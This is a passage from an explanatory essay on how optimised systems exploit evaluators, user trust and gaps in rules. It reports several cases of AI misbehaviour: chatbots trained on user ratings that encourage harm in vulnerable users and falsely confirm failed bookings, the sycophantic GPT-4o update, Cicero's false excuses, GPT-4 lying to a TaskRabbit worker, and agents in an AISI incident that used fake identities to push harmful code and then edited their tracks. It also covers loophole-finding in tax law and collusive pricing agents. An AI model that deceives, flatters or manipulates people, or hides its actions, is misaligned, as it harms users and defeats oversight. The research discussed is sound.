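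The published correlations also come mostly from ordinary questions and responses, rather than from the outputs of a system trained to score well with the judges. Training against a panel favours outputs that all its members misjudge, as it did with the ensembles. The correlations may therefore underestimate how often the judges make the same errors on such a system's outputs.

### Local and shared blind spots

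The blind spots that are clearly specific to one evaluator come from accidents of its training. A second reward model trained with a different random seed was enough to expose part of the error in the outputs the first scored highest. Smaller AI judges also have different blind spots from the leading ones, but it is hard to interpret a response scoring lower with a smaller judge. On the same responses, the five smaller models were right only about two-thirds of the time when they compared responses directly, so honest work would often lose points too.

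Other blind spots are shared by everyone who works under the same conditions. A 5,000-token passage takes about a quarter of an hour to read at a typical speed, and the evaluators had three minutes. Replacing them with 35 other people would probably have changed little if the time limit had stayed. But these blind spots weren't permanent features of human judgement. People with enough time had found the correct answers to the same questions, and the full sets of tests exposed programs that the students had approved.

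The most widely shared blind spots in these studies occur in evaluators trained on similar data. Examples include reward models' bias toward lists and long summaries, and the errors shared by leading AI judges from competing companies. A new evaluator of the same kind will usually have these blind spots too. Some come from people, because a reward model trained on human verdicts learns the mistakes in them. If AI judges make the same mistake as the people who supply the reference answers, studies of correlated errors will count it as correct.

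## Exploits of people's trust, in training on user feedback and in use

Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators to find errors. A chatbot's users are in a weaker position to find them. They often ask about things they don't know, nobody pays them to check the answers, and many want advice about their own lives. They also rate the answers, and developers can use those ratings in training.

### How a thumbs-up becomes a reward

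Some chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with each reply. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why developers want to train on these clicks. Users provide them for free, whereas annotators must be paid. Satisfied users spend more time on the service. Clicks also let a system adapt to what each user likes.

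Christiano and colleagues' method requires a comparison between two clips, but a user normally sees only one reply. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains a model on single replies, each labelled good or bad. KTO makes the model more likely to produce replies like the good ones and less likely to produce ones like the bad. Users then talk to the updated model and rate it, and the cycle repeats.

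A thumbs-up shows only that the user was pleased at that moment. Williams and colleagues list several possible reasons besides a good answer. People like replies that confirm their opinions, and they may like advice that will harm them later. They can't see everything the system does, so they may thank it for a booking it never made. A few may reward harmful replies on purpose to get more of them.

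Paid annotators have most of these weaknesses too, but a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's messages, and any record of earlier conversations, give the model clues about that person, so it can learn to treat different users differently.

### Training on simulated users

To find out what such training produces, Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that behaved well in nearly all their tests because of its earlier safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. There were four settings:

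- A user tells a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as drug use or violence.
- A user asks for help with a booking, and the booking tool fails without the user seeing the error.
- A user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time.
- A user asks a political question, and the wording reveals the user's own opinion.

In the first experiments, every simulated user gave ratings that a model could exploit. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. The therapist encouraged users to give in to their temptations, and the political chatbot agreed with any view, however extreme. The booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, to talk users out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the size of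 the Llama model, also learned harmful behaviour.

Not every user of a therapy chatbot would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users in this setting into two groups. A language model wrote a short background for each user, which implied either that the person was gullible and relied too much on the chatbot, or that the person made independent decisions. Only the gullible users gave exploitable ratings. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This still happened when the backgrounds no longer described the vulnerable users as gullible.

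An invented example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose ordinary users approve of 80% of honest replies and 20% of replies that encourage harm. Vulnerable users, who make up 2% of users, approve of 30% of honest replies and 90% of those that encourage harm. The table gives the average approval for three ways of behaving, first with this mix of users and then in a transfer test with no vulnerable users.

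| Behaviour | Approval with 2% vulnerable users | Approval with none | Fall $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 79.0% | 80.0% | −1.0 |
| Encourages everyone | 21.4% | 20.0% | 1.4 |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 80.2% | 80.0% | 0.2 |

The targeted behaviour scores best, though its average lead over honesty is only 1.2 points. Training adjusts the model conversation by conversation, however, and in conversations with vulnerable users the lead is 60 points. If the model could not recognise vulnerable users, it could not target them, and honesty would score best by a wide margin.

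The last column shows that removing the vulnerable users, the feature a targeted exploit relies on, lowers the model's score by only 0.2 points. The model can fall back on honest behaviour, whereas Layzell's radio had no other way of producing an output. A transfer test can reveal an exploit only if it removes the feature the exploit relies on, but even that isn't always enough.

### Remedies that fell short

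Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing standard safety data into every round of training, had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

The second was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, check each conversation and discard any in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that scored harm from 1 to 5 and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, yet the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to steer users away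 from booking at all. Customers will eventually discover a missing ticket, but they may never realise that the assistant was using an excuse, such as doubts about the weather in New York, to avoid making the booking.

Public benchmarks for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) and for toxic language mostly missed the problem. Models trained on fully exploitable ratings often scored no worse than the original model, and in the experiment with 2% vulnerable users the scores showed no difference. Adding safety data improved the benchmark scores without making the AI therapist much less harmful, so a developer who relied on those scores would have wrongly concluded that the safety data had worked.

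The models' written reasoning was of limited help. When Williams and colleagues let a trained therapist model write private notes before answering, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. In many notes, it also openly discussed manipulating the user, supposedly for the user's benefit. However, such notes may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

All these results depend on the simulated users. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful replies, so the experiments show that training finds this weakness where it exists, but not how many real people have it. Until someone tries the strategies on real users, we can't rule out that they are artifact exploits of the software that played the users. That test would require deploying a harmful chatbot repeatedly, which would be expensive and possibly unethical.

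Some of the strategies seem more likely than others to work on real users. Real customers, like simulated ones, can't see that a booking has failed, so the false confirmation should please them until they need the ticket. The setting in which users ask whether to try something harmful is less convincing. Its simulated users enjoyed the harmful activity and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. They cite the experiments by Wen and colleagues as evidence that similar effects occur with real people, but those experiments tested hired evaluators rather than users.

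### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts, explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations.

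Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the clicks probably increased the sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The updated model praised people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. A small number of real users also tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite these testers' concerns because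 users had responded well.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that the model was not behaving acceptably. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The flattery counts as an exploit because it earned approval in a way that OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage. Lambert's phrase "sim=real" fits here because the clicks in training, in the trial and after release all came from ChatGPT users. A trial on the same kind of people could only confirm that they liked the flattery.

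The cause of the flattery is less certain. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes retraining the model without the new signal or gives approval figures for the trial. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter account, attributes the "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies to too much weight on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a release over such concerns even when user trials look good.

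At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The exploit lasted only a few days after release because the company ended it, so nobody knows whether users would have tired of the flattery on their own.

### How widely people prefer flattery

Later studies compared flattering and less flattering chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted a sycophantic model's ability and moral integrity more than those of a less sycophantic one. The paper warns that such preferences could reward sycophancy despite its risks.

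In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations made a clear difference. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it had given the most useful advice. A thumbs-up combines feeling understood with finding the advice useful, so a developer who trains on it can't tell which reaction the model is learning to produce.

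*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found more mixed results. Participants used an objective chatbot, an ordinary one, or one of two sycophantic ones. They trusted the objective chatbot less than the ordinary one, with average ratings of 3.73 and 4.26 out of 5. But the ordinary chatbot also had the highest average ratings for trust and satisfaction, ahead of both sycophantic versions. The chatbot's style made little difference to how long people kept talking.

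If this result is typical, approval rises with warmth up to a point and then levels off or falls, so training on approval would not push a model toward ever more flattery. It might still make a model less honest, since the objective chatbot scored lowest, although people may have disliked its manner more than its honesty. Almost half the people in the three-way choice preferred a chatbot that didn't flatter them. Discussions in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* averaged between three and four exchanges, too few to show whether flattery loses its appeal over months of use.

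### Persuasion and exploitation

A chatbot that changes someone's mind with a true and relevant argument has not exploited their trust, even if it earns a reward for the change. One way to tell this kind of persuasion from an exploit is to ask whether the person would still be convinced after learning all the information the chatbot had, including which of its claims were false.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI and expert human persuaders, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. They weren't told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated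 to politics.

Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems also moved opinions 5.9 points more than professional canvassers from a fundraising company did. The AI systems were more persuasive on all ten policies, and their advantage was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 groups into which Hackenburg and colleagues divided the participants.

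The AI systems' lead seems to come from the amount of information they give. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the systems did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

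Participants were also bad at spotting false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

The experiments show a weakness that an exploit could use, but they don't show an exploit, because Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI systems to persuade by providing information and didn't train them on the results. A system trained to maximise agreement at the end of a conversation would get about as much reward for a false claim as for a true one, and false claims are easier to produce because they don't have to match any facts.

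### How long persuasion lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the effect of the AI systems had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

In a fourth study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser whose company had raised money for that charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI system raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

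This decline protects training less than it might seem to. Users click thumbs-up during or just after a conversation, when the effect is strongest, so the system receives the full reward even if the effect is gone a year later. Developers could measure opinions after several months instead, but the effects of honest arguments would probably fade too, and the delay would favour arguments with lasting effects, whether or not they are true.

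People might also become more resistant once they know what they are dealing with. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, though such a label doesn't explain how a tactic works. They also coached debaters for eight hours with a tool that showed how the AI would have argued, but this narrowed the AI systems' lead only slightly. The coaching was for persuaders, and training listeners might give a different result.

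### An excuse that wears out

The follow-up survey measured how long the effect of a conversation lasts, but not whether the same tactic works on the same person again. A little evidence on this comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Meta's AI system Cicero (2022) played it by exchanging written messages with people.

Cicero's designers trained it not to announce false plans, partly because players who lie lose the trust they need later. A filter also blocked any message that would hurt Cicero's position. So when Cicero planned a move that an ally would dislike, the filter blocked its honest messages, and it fell silent. After the move, it often apologised and claimed that it hadn't seen the ally's message in time. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, told Dharna and colleagues that this worked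 surprisingly well, as long as Cicero didn't use it several times on the same player. Allies often forgave what they took for a mistake and went on cooperating.

Zijlstra suspects that Cicero picked up the excuse from human games, where people commonly say this after a silence. Cicero's honesty training covered what it was going to do, so the rule didn't apply to an excuse about what had already happened, even though the excuse violated the rule's purpose. Zijlstra's account is an experienced player's recollection and doesn't include success rates.

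If he is right, the usual test of whether a trick works on other people will hide its decline. Suppose an excuse works 80% of the time on first use and 20% of the time after that. A tester who recruits new players for every trial will keep measuring 80%, while one who keeps the same players for five uses will measure an average of 32%. In training, too, a system that rarely meets the same person twice keeps the higher success rate, while one that talks to the same people every day has less to gain from the trick.

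### The worker and the CAPTCHA

In a well-known story, GPT-4 decided to hire a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and tricked him by pretending to be blind. *The TaskRabbit example*, by ARC Evals (now METR), records what happened. The group was testing what the model could do with some human help.

The researchers came up with the idea of hiring someone. They told the model to pay a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, and gave it a false name and an account on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. A researcher carried out the model's commands in a web browser. When another CAPTCHA blocked the login, the model proposed delegating it to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced this proposal with a hint that the TaskRabbit worker could solve CAPTCHAs, and the model asked the worker for help.

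The lie did come from the model. After solving one puzzle, the worker asked, half joking, whether he was talking to a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse, then told him that it had a vision impairment. He solved the next puzzle, but it expired before the model entered his answer.

According to the record, a language model produced a plausible lie without being told to, and the person continued to help. This doesn't establish that he continued because of the lie, since he had already accepted payment and solved one puzzle before asking. The model also received no reward for deceiving him, so this was deception in use rather than an exploit learned from people's ratings.

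### The maintainer who refused

More capable models have since tried to deceive people who had more reason to be suspicious. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, describes a July 2026 incident in its *Incident Report*. AISI was running seven models on a cybersecurity challenge, 122 times in total. In ten of these runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

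In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public open-source project. Maintainers of such projects review changes that outsiders propose. The agent created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. In another case, a member of the public suspected that a piece of code was harmful and opened it only in an isolated environment.

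These refusals are evidence that human trust can't be exploited in every setting. Maintainers are expected to look for bad code, and they can take as long as they need and refuse whenever something seems wrong. A user who asks a chatbot for comfort is in a different frame of mind.

AISI is cautious about what the incident shows. It had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters, which is not how the public uses these models. Some agents also had faulty instructions that made the challenge seem impossible to solve by permitted means, but others with correct instructions acted the same way. AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but it warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

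A single refusal is also weak evidence of how often such pressure would succeed. If one in three maintainers would have approved the code, this one still had a 67% chance of refusing. An agent can also easily approach many projects. If every maintainer refused 95% of the time, and their decisions were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 approved. If maintainers warned one another, their decisions would no longer be independent and that chance would be lower.

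## Exploits of gaps in rules and markets, and how long they last

If a tax law as written allows a deduction, the tax office normally has to accept it, even if no legislator foresaw that use, whereas a software maintainer can reject code because something about it seems wrong. A gap in a rule is therefore a real feature of the world. A simulator only imitates the physics of a room, but the text of a tax law is the law itself, so a strategy worked out on paper should work for every taxpayer the law covers.

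*The Coming AI Hackers* (Schneier, 2021) treats the tax code as a kind of software that takes a year's financial information and outputs the tax owed. Like software, it has bugs, some from careless drafting and others from unforeseen interactions between provisions. Security specialists call a bug that someone can use, in this case to pay less tax, a vulnerability. Schneier compares tax lawyers and accountants to the hackers who search programs for vulnerabilities. In the United States, these lawyers and accountants have about 70,000 pages to search, of which about 2,600 are statutes and the rest are regulations and rulings.

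Schneier expects AI systems to find such gaps in two ways. Someone may give a system the tax code and ask it for loopholes, or a system with an ordinary goal, such as maximum profit, may find one without being asked. He considers the second case more dangerous because people might never find out. In 2021 he thought ambiguity would protect most laws for a while, since a computer can search only rules it can process. He expected AI to find its first loopholes in finance, where the rules are easier to compute.

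### Searching tax law for loopholes

One way around the ambiguity is to translate the law into a formal language. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025) did this in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* so that a planning program could search the translated rules for profitable sequences of actions. The translation takes a lot of work, and it brings back a reality gap, because if the translator makes a mistake, the program may find a loophole that exists only in the translation. That would be an artifact exploit, and checking the strategy against the original text would expose it.

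Language models can sometimes work out tax strategies directly from the legal text. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested two models on 36 known US tax strategies, 29 of them from a public list kept by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The models received the relevant legal texts, a taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, but none of the strategy's steps. A tax-law expert graded their answers from 0 to 3, with 3 for a strategy that was legally sound, met the goal and made commercial sense. OpenAI's o1-preview earned a 3 on 11 of the 36 tasks (31%) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 7 (19%). Both models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better.

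One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. In it, a taxpayer holds the largest share of an investment fund, and the fund buys a straddle, a pair of positions in which one gains whatever the other loses. The fund sells the losing position first, so most of the tax loss goes to the taxpayer. The other investors then put in more money, which shrinks the taxpayer's share, and later in the same tax year the fund sells the winning position. If the taxpayer's share falls from 90% to 10% and each position moves by $100, the taxpayer reports a loss of $90 and a gain of $10, although the two positions together lost nothing. US law restricts straddles, but selling both positions within one tax year avoids the restrictions. Blair-Stanek and colleagues found no earlier description of the strategy in their search of court decisions and IRS documents, though tax advisers may have used the idea in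 private.

Each prompt contained the provisions behind a real strategy, cut down from tens or hundreds of pages, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could pick out the promising provisions from the whole tax code. The models were also poor at recognising failures. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each known strategy so that it could not work, and three newer models called between 12 and 20 of the 36 unworkable strategies viable. Anyone using such a model to search for loopholes would need an expert to sort the results.

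"Viable" is a lower standard than "correct". In US tax law, a taxpayer who discloses a strategy may avoid penalties if it has a reasonable legal basis, even if a court would reject it. According to Blair-Stanek and colleagues, many strategies meet this lower standard but would fail in court, and the people who use them hope to escape an audit. The rule in force therefore depends on how courts read the law and how often anyone checks compliance, as well as on the law's wording.

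A loophole in a law also works only where that law applies. If $p$ is again the share of new settings that contain the feature, a gap in a US statute has $p = 1$ among American taxpayers in the same circumstances and $p = 0$ among taxpayers in Germany.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Exploits that nobody asks for are likely to appear in pricing software. The software is rewarded for profit, and rival firms make more profit if they all charge high prices. Competition law forbids firms to agree on prices, but software might learn to keep them high without any agreement. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, write that a firm that adopts such software on its own would not violate the competition statutes of most jurisdictions. The firm's owners might welcome the strategy, but it is an exploit from the point of view of the legislators, who wanted firms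 to compete.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning agents would do this. In their main experiment, two simulated firms sell similar products, and in each period both choose one of 15 prices at the same time. An agent sees only the two prices from the previous period, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For each situation $s$ and each price $a$, it keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run profit from charging that price. After every period it corrects one estimate:

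$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Bigl[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Bigr].$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit the agent just made and $s'$ is the situation that follows. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each new result moves the estimate, and $\delta$ sets how much future profit counts. Computer scientists call this method Q-learning. The agents try many random prices at first and fewer over time, until they always charge the price with the highest estimate.

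Calvano and colleagues measured profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit, earned when neither firm could do better by changing only its own price, and 1 is the profit a monopolist would earn. The agents reached between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the learning settings, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate. With three or four firms, profits were lower but still well above the competitive level.

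High prices alone don't prove collusion, because agents that learn badly may also overcharge. So Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to cut its price for a single period. The other agent cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to their old prices. In more than 95% of cases, the first agent lost more from this response than it had gained from its own cut, so Calvano and colleagues describe the response as a punishment that keeps prices high. Punishment works only on an agent that gives weight to future profit, and reducing that weight, $\delta$, to 0.35 lowered the profit measure to 0.16.

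### Changing the rival

Every agent in these tests faced the rival it had trained with. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) froze trained agents and matched them with agents from other training runs, which amounts to a transfer test. Collusion broke down and prices fell to around the competitive level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test with 1,024 pairs. Pairs that had trained together averaged 0.67 on a scale like Calvano's, but for prices instead of profits. New pairs averaged 0.13, which is 80% lower.

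The customers, costs and available prices were the same for the new pairs, so the strategy must have relied on how one particular rival had learned to respond. A rival's habits are also a real feature of a market, but few rivals will have exactly those habits. The strategy is therefore more like Layzell's radio than a tax loophole, and the brittleness signal detected it.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also doubt that the agents were punishing anything. When they forced an agent to raise its price, which is no threat to its rival, the rival usually cut its own price, just as it had when the agent was forced to cut. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from every starting point, so their return after a price cut is weak evidence of deterrence. A one-period cut lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best possible plan against the same frozen rival raised profit by 17.5%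 on average.

If they are right, prices stay high because the agents have stopped trying alternatives. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning agents can get stuck at high prices this way once they stop experimenting. The exploit would then last only until a competitor undercut the agents at a profit, either by continuing to experiment or because a person noticed the opportunity. Effective punishment would deter such a competitor. Calvano and colleagues' calculations favour punishment as the explanation, since their agents lost only about 0.2% on average by not giving the best reply to each other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso don't dispute that figure, but they trained their agents somewhat differently and use another measure, so the size of the opportunity remains unsettled.

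Eschenbaum and colleagues also made collusion pass the test by letting each agent see its own last price but not its rival's. The agent then could not fit its strategy to one rival's behaviour, and it learned a simpler strategy that kept prices high against new rivals in a range of market conditions. Jakobi's randomised simulations had used the same principle to make robot controllers transferable. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their pricing software.

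Newer work uses language models as pricing agents. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they attract interest because they can follow written instructions in many different markets, whereas Q-learning agents often need long training and competitors may be able to exploit them. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that existing studies of pricing algorithms mostly pair identical or nearly identical agents, while real firms use different models, instructions and information. It therefore examines agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1 in a repeated pricing game where the agents can differ, for instance in how much weight they give to future profit. The question is again whether the behavior transfers, in this case to different rivals. But if several firms rent the same model, a new rival may be a copy of the old one, so changing the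 rival would reveal little.

### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. Since 2013, they have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time, so that drivers can find the cheapest fuel. Pricing software can use the same data to monitor rivals, so a rule meant to strengthen competition may also help stations avoid it. AI-based pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) analysed the prices of every station in the country from 2016 to 2018.

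No public record shows which stations use the software, so Assad and colleagues looked for abrupt shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how fast it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifted within four weeks, which was true of about 30% of stations, mostly in mid-2017. Well-managed stations might both adopt early and earn more, which would make the software look better than it is. To address this, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that a brand's policy doesn't depend on one station's circumstances.

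| Local market | Change in margins after adoption |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No statistically significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | About +38% (3.2 cents per litre) |

Across all adopters, margins rose by about 9%, but stations with no competitors saw no clear gain. Software that only predicted demand or wholesale costs better should have helped those stations too, which suggests that the software raised margins by weakening competition. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software, as one would expect if it had to learn. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but not a rival's price increase.

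The overall pattern is better established than the percentages, which changed between versions of the paper. An earlier version put the rise for two adopting stations at 28%. Clark and Ershov, two of the paper's authors, summarise a later version that uses four markers of adoption and counts about 20% of stations as adopters. It puts the rise at about 15% on average, and at almost 40% in markets of two or three stations that all adopted. The version published in 2024 reports the same pattern. Margins rise only for stations that have competitors, and in small markets only if every station adopts.

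It is harder to show that the stations' software learned to collude as Calvano's agents did. Vendors reveal little about their methods, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing. The timing doesn't fit either. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that German petrol prices change about once an hour, so the million steps that Q-learning needs would take dozens of years. With typical settings, Calvano's agents took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years at one period an hour, but German margins started to rise after one year. Neighbouring stations may instead have bought the same product, and it may have set their prices using data from all of them. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software to find out.

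The German study is good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition in a real market. It doesn't show that the simulated agents' strategies transfer to real markets, because nobody knows whether the stations used similar agents. Pricing software can also learn a strategy directly from live sales, without transferring one from a simulation.

### What publication does to a trading strategy

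Neither set of pricing studies shows what happens to a strategy after it becomes widely known. Researchers can measure this in stock markets, because academics publish trading strategies on known dates. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) followed 97 variables that earlier studies had used to predict which stocks would earn more. People found these predictors, and trading on them breaks no rule. But the search resembles AI training, because researchers who try many ideas on the same historical data tend to keep the ones that score well.

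McLean and Pontiff compared the returns of published strategies over three periods: the years the original study covered, the later years before its publication, and the years after publication. Compared with the first period, returns were on average 26% lower in the second and 58% lower in the third.

A predictor that worked partly by luck in the original data loses that luck in new data, whether or not anyone else knows about the predictor. A transfer test measures this kind of loss. The fall from 100 to 74 means the loss is at most 26% of the original return, since some of the fall may come from investors who heard of the strategy early and traded on it. The first fall already includes the lost luck, so McLean and Pontiff attribute the further 32 points to investors who read the research. McLean explained to Fortune (2012) that investors who trade on a published strategy move prices closer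 to what the stocks are worth, which leaves less profit for the next investor.

This fall of 32 points is an estimate of adaptation, which no test on new data before publication could have revealed. The estimate assumes that nothing else reduced returns over the same years. If trading had also become cheaper, for example, investors might have removed some of the profit without reading any research. The estimate also depends on the choice of predictors. In a 2013 draft with 82 predictors, the falls were about 10% and 35%, which would leave 25 points for adaptation. The first of those falls was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

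On average, the strategies kept 42% of their original return after publication, and returns were higher for those involving risky stocks that are hard to trade. Investors have less reason to compete away a profit when doing so is expensive or risky, so an exploit can keep part of its value after it becomes public.

### What closes a loophole and what delays it

A trading strategy becomes less profitable as more people use it, but a tax loophole is worth as much to the thousandth taxpayer as to the first. The loophole therefore passes any test that tries it on other taxpayers under the same law, and it keeps working until somebody notices it and changes the rule or how officials and courts apply it.

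A gap in the rules can close quickly. In 2017, Congress limited the deduction for property taxes, starting with the 2018 tax year. Some taxpayers realised that they could pay their 2018 property tax before the end of 2017 and deduct it under the old rules. On 27 December 2017, the IRS announced that this would work only if the local authority had also assessed the tax in 2017. Schneier writes that this ruled out most cases. The trick would have stopped working four days later anyway. The IRS could act so fast because it only had to explain how existing law applied.

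Changing the law itself takes longer. An error in the same 2017 act left some families of dead service members with surprise tax bills of $10,000 or more. Schneier says everyone acknowledged the mistake, but a news report he cites from November 2019, almost two years later, describes lawmakers as still under pressure to correct it. Nobody profited from that error, but people who save money through a loophole have a reason to lobby against closing it.

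For some loopholes, no single body is clearly responsible. In the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", American companies used Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to move profits to places with low taxes or none. The gap came from how several countries' laws interacted, so no single legislature had written it. Schneier notes that even within one country, it can be unclear whether the legislature, the courts or the tax authority should act.

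Authorities must also know that someone is using a gap. Tax advisers keep their strategies secret, and petrol stations don't announce that they use pricing software. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government on competition, said it needed more evidence on algorithms before recommending changes to the law. The petrol study appeared in a journal in 2024, seven years after the software became widely available. Its evidence of higher margins would not be enough to decide a legal case, because authorities have traditionally looked for communication between firms, and it is hard to prove that collusion caused a high price.

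Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that punish price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso show that the rival also cuts its price after a price increase, so a test that treats this response as punishment might misidentify what keeps prices high. An algorithm might also charge competitive prices against the authority's unfamiliar test agent but high prices against its usual rival.

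AI could make the delays more harmful by finding gaps faster than institutions close them. Suppose people find 20 loopholes a year and each stays open for three years, so about 60 are open at any time. If AI systems raise the number found to 200 a year, about 600 will be open, even if each still takes three years to close. Closing each one would probably take longer, because the same committees, courts and officials would have ten times as many to deal with.

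The same tools can also help people who want to close the gaps. Blair-Stanek and colleagues shared all 36 of their strategies with IRS researchers and published only five. Schneier proposes that legislators, journalists or watchdog groups use AI to search a bill for loopholes before it becomes law. He expects this to favour defenders in the long run, but only after a dangerous transition, because checking new bills doesn't close gaps in laws already in force.

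## Other ways to detect an exploit that works everywhere

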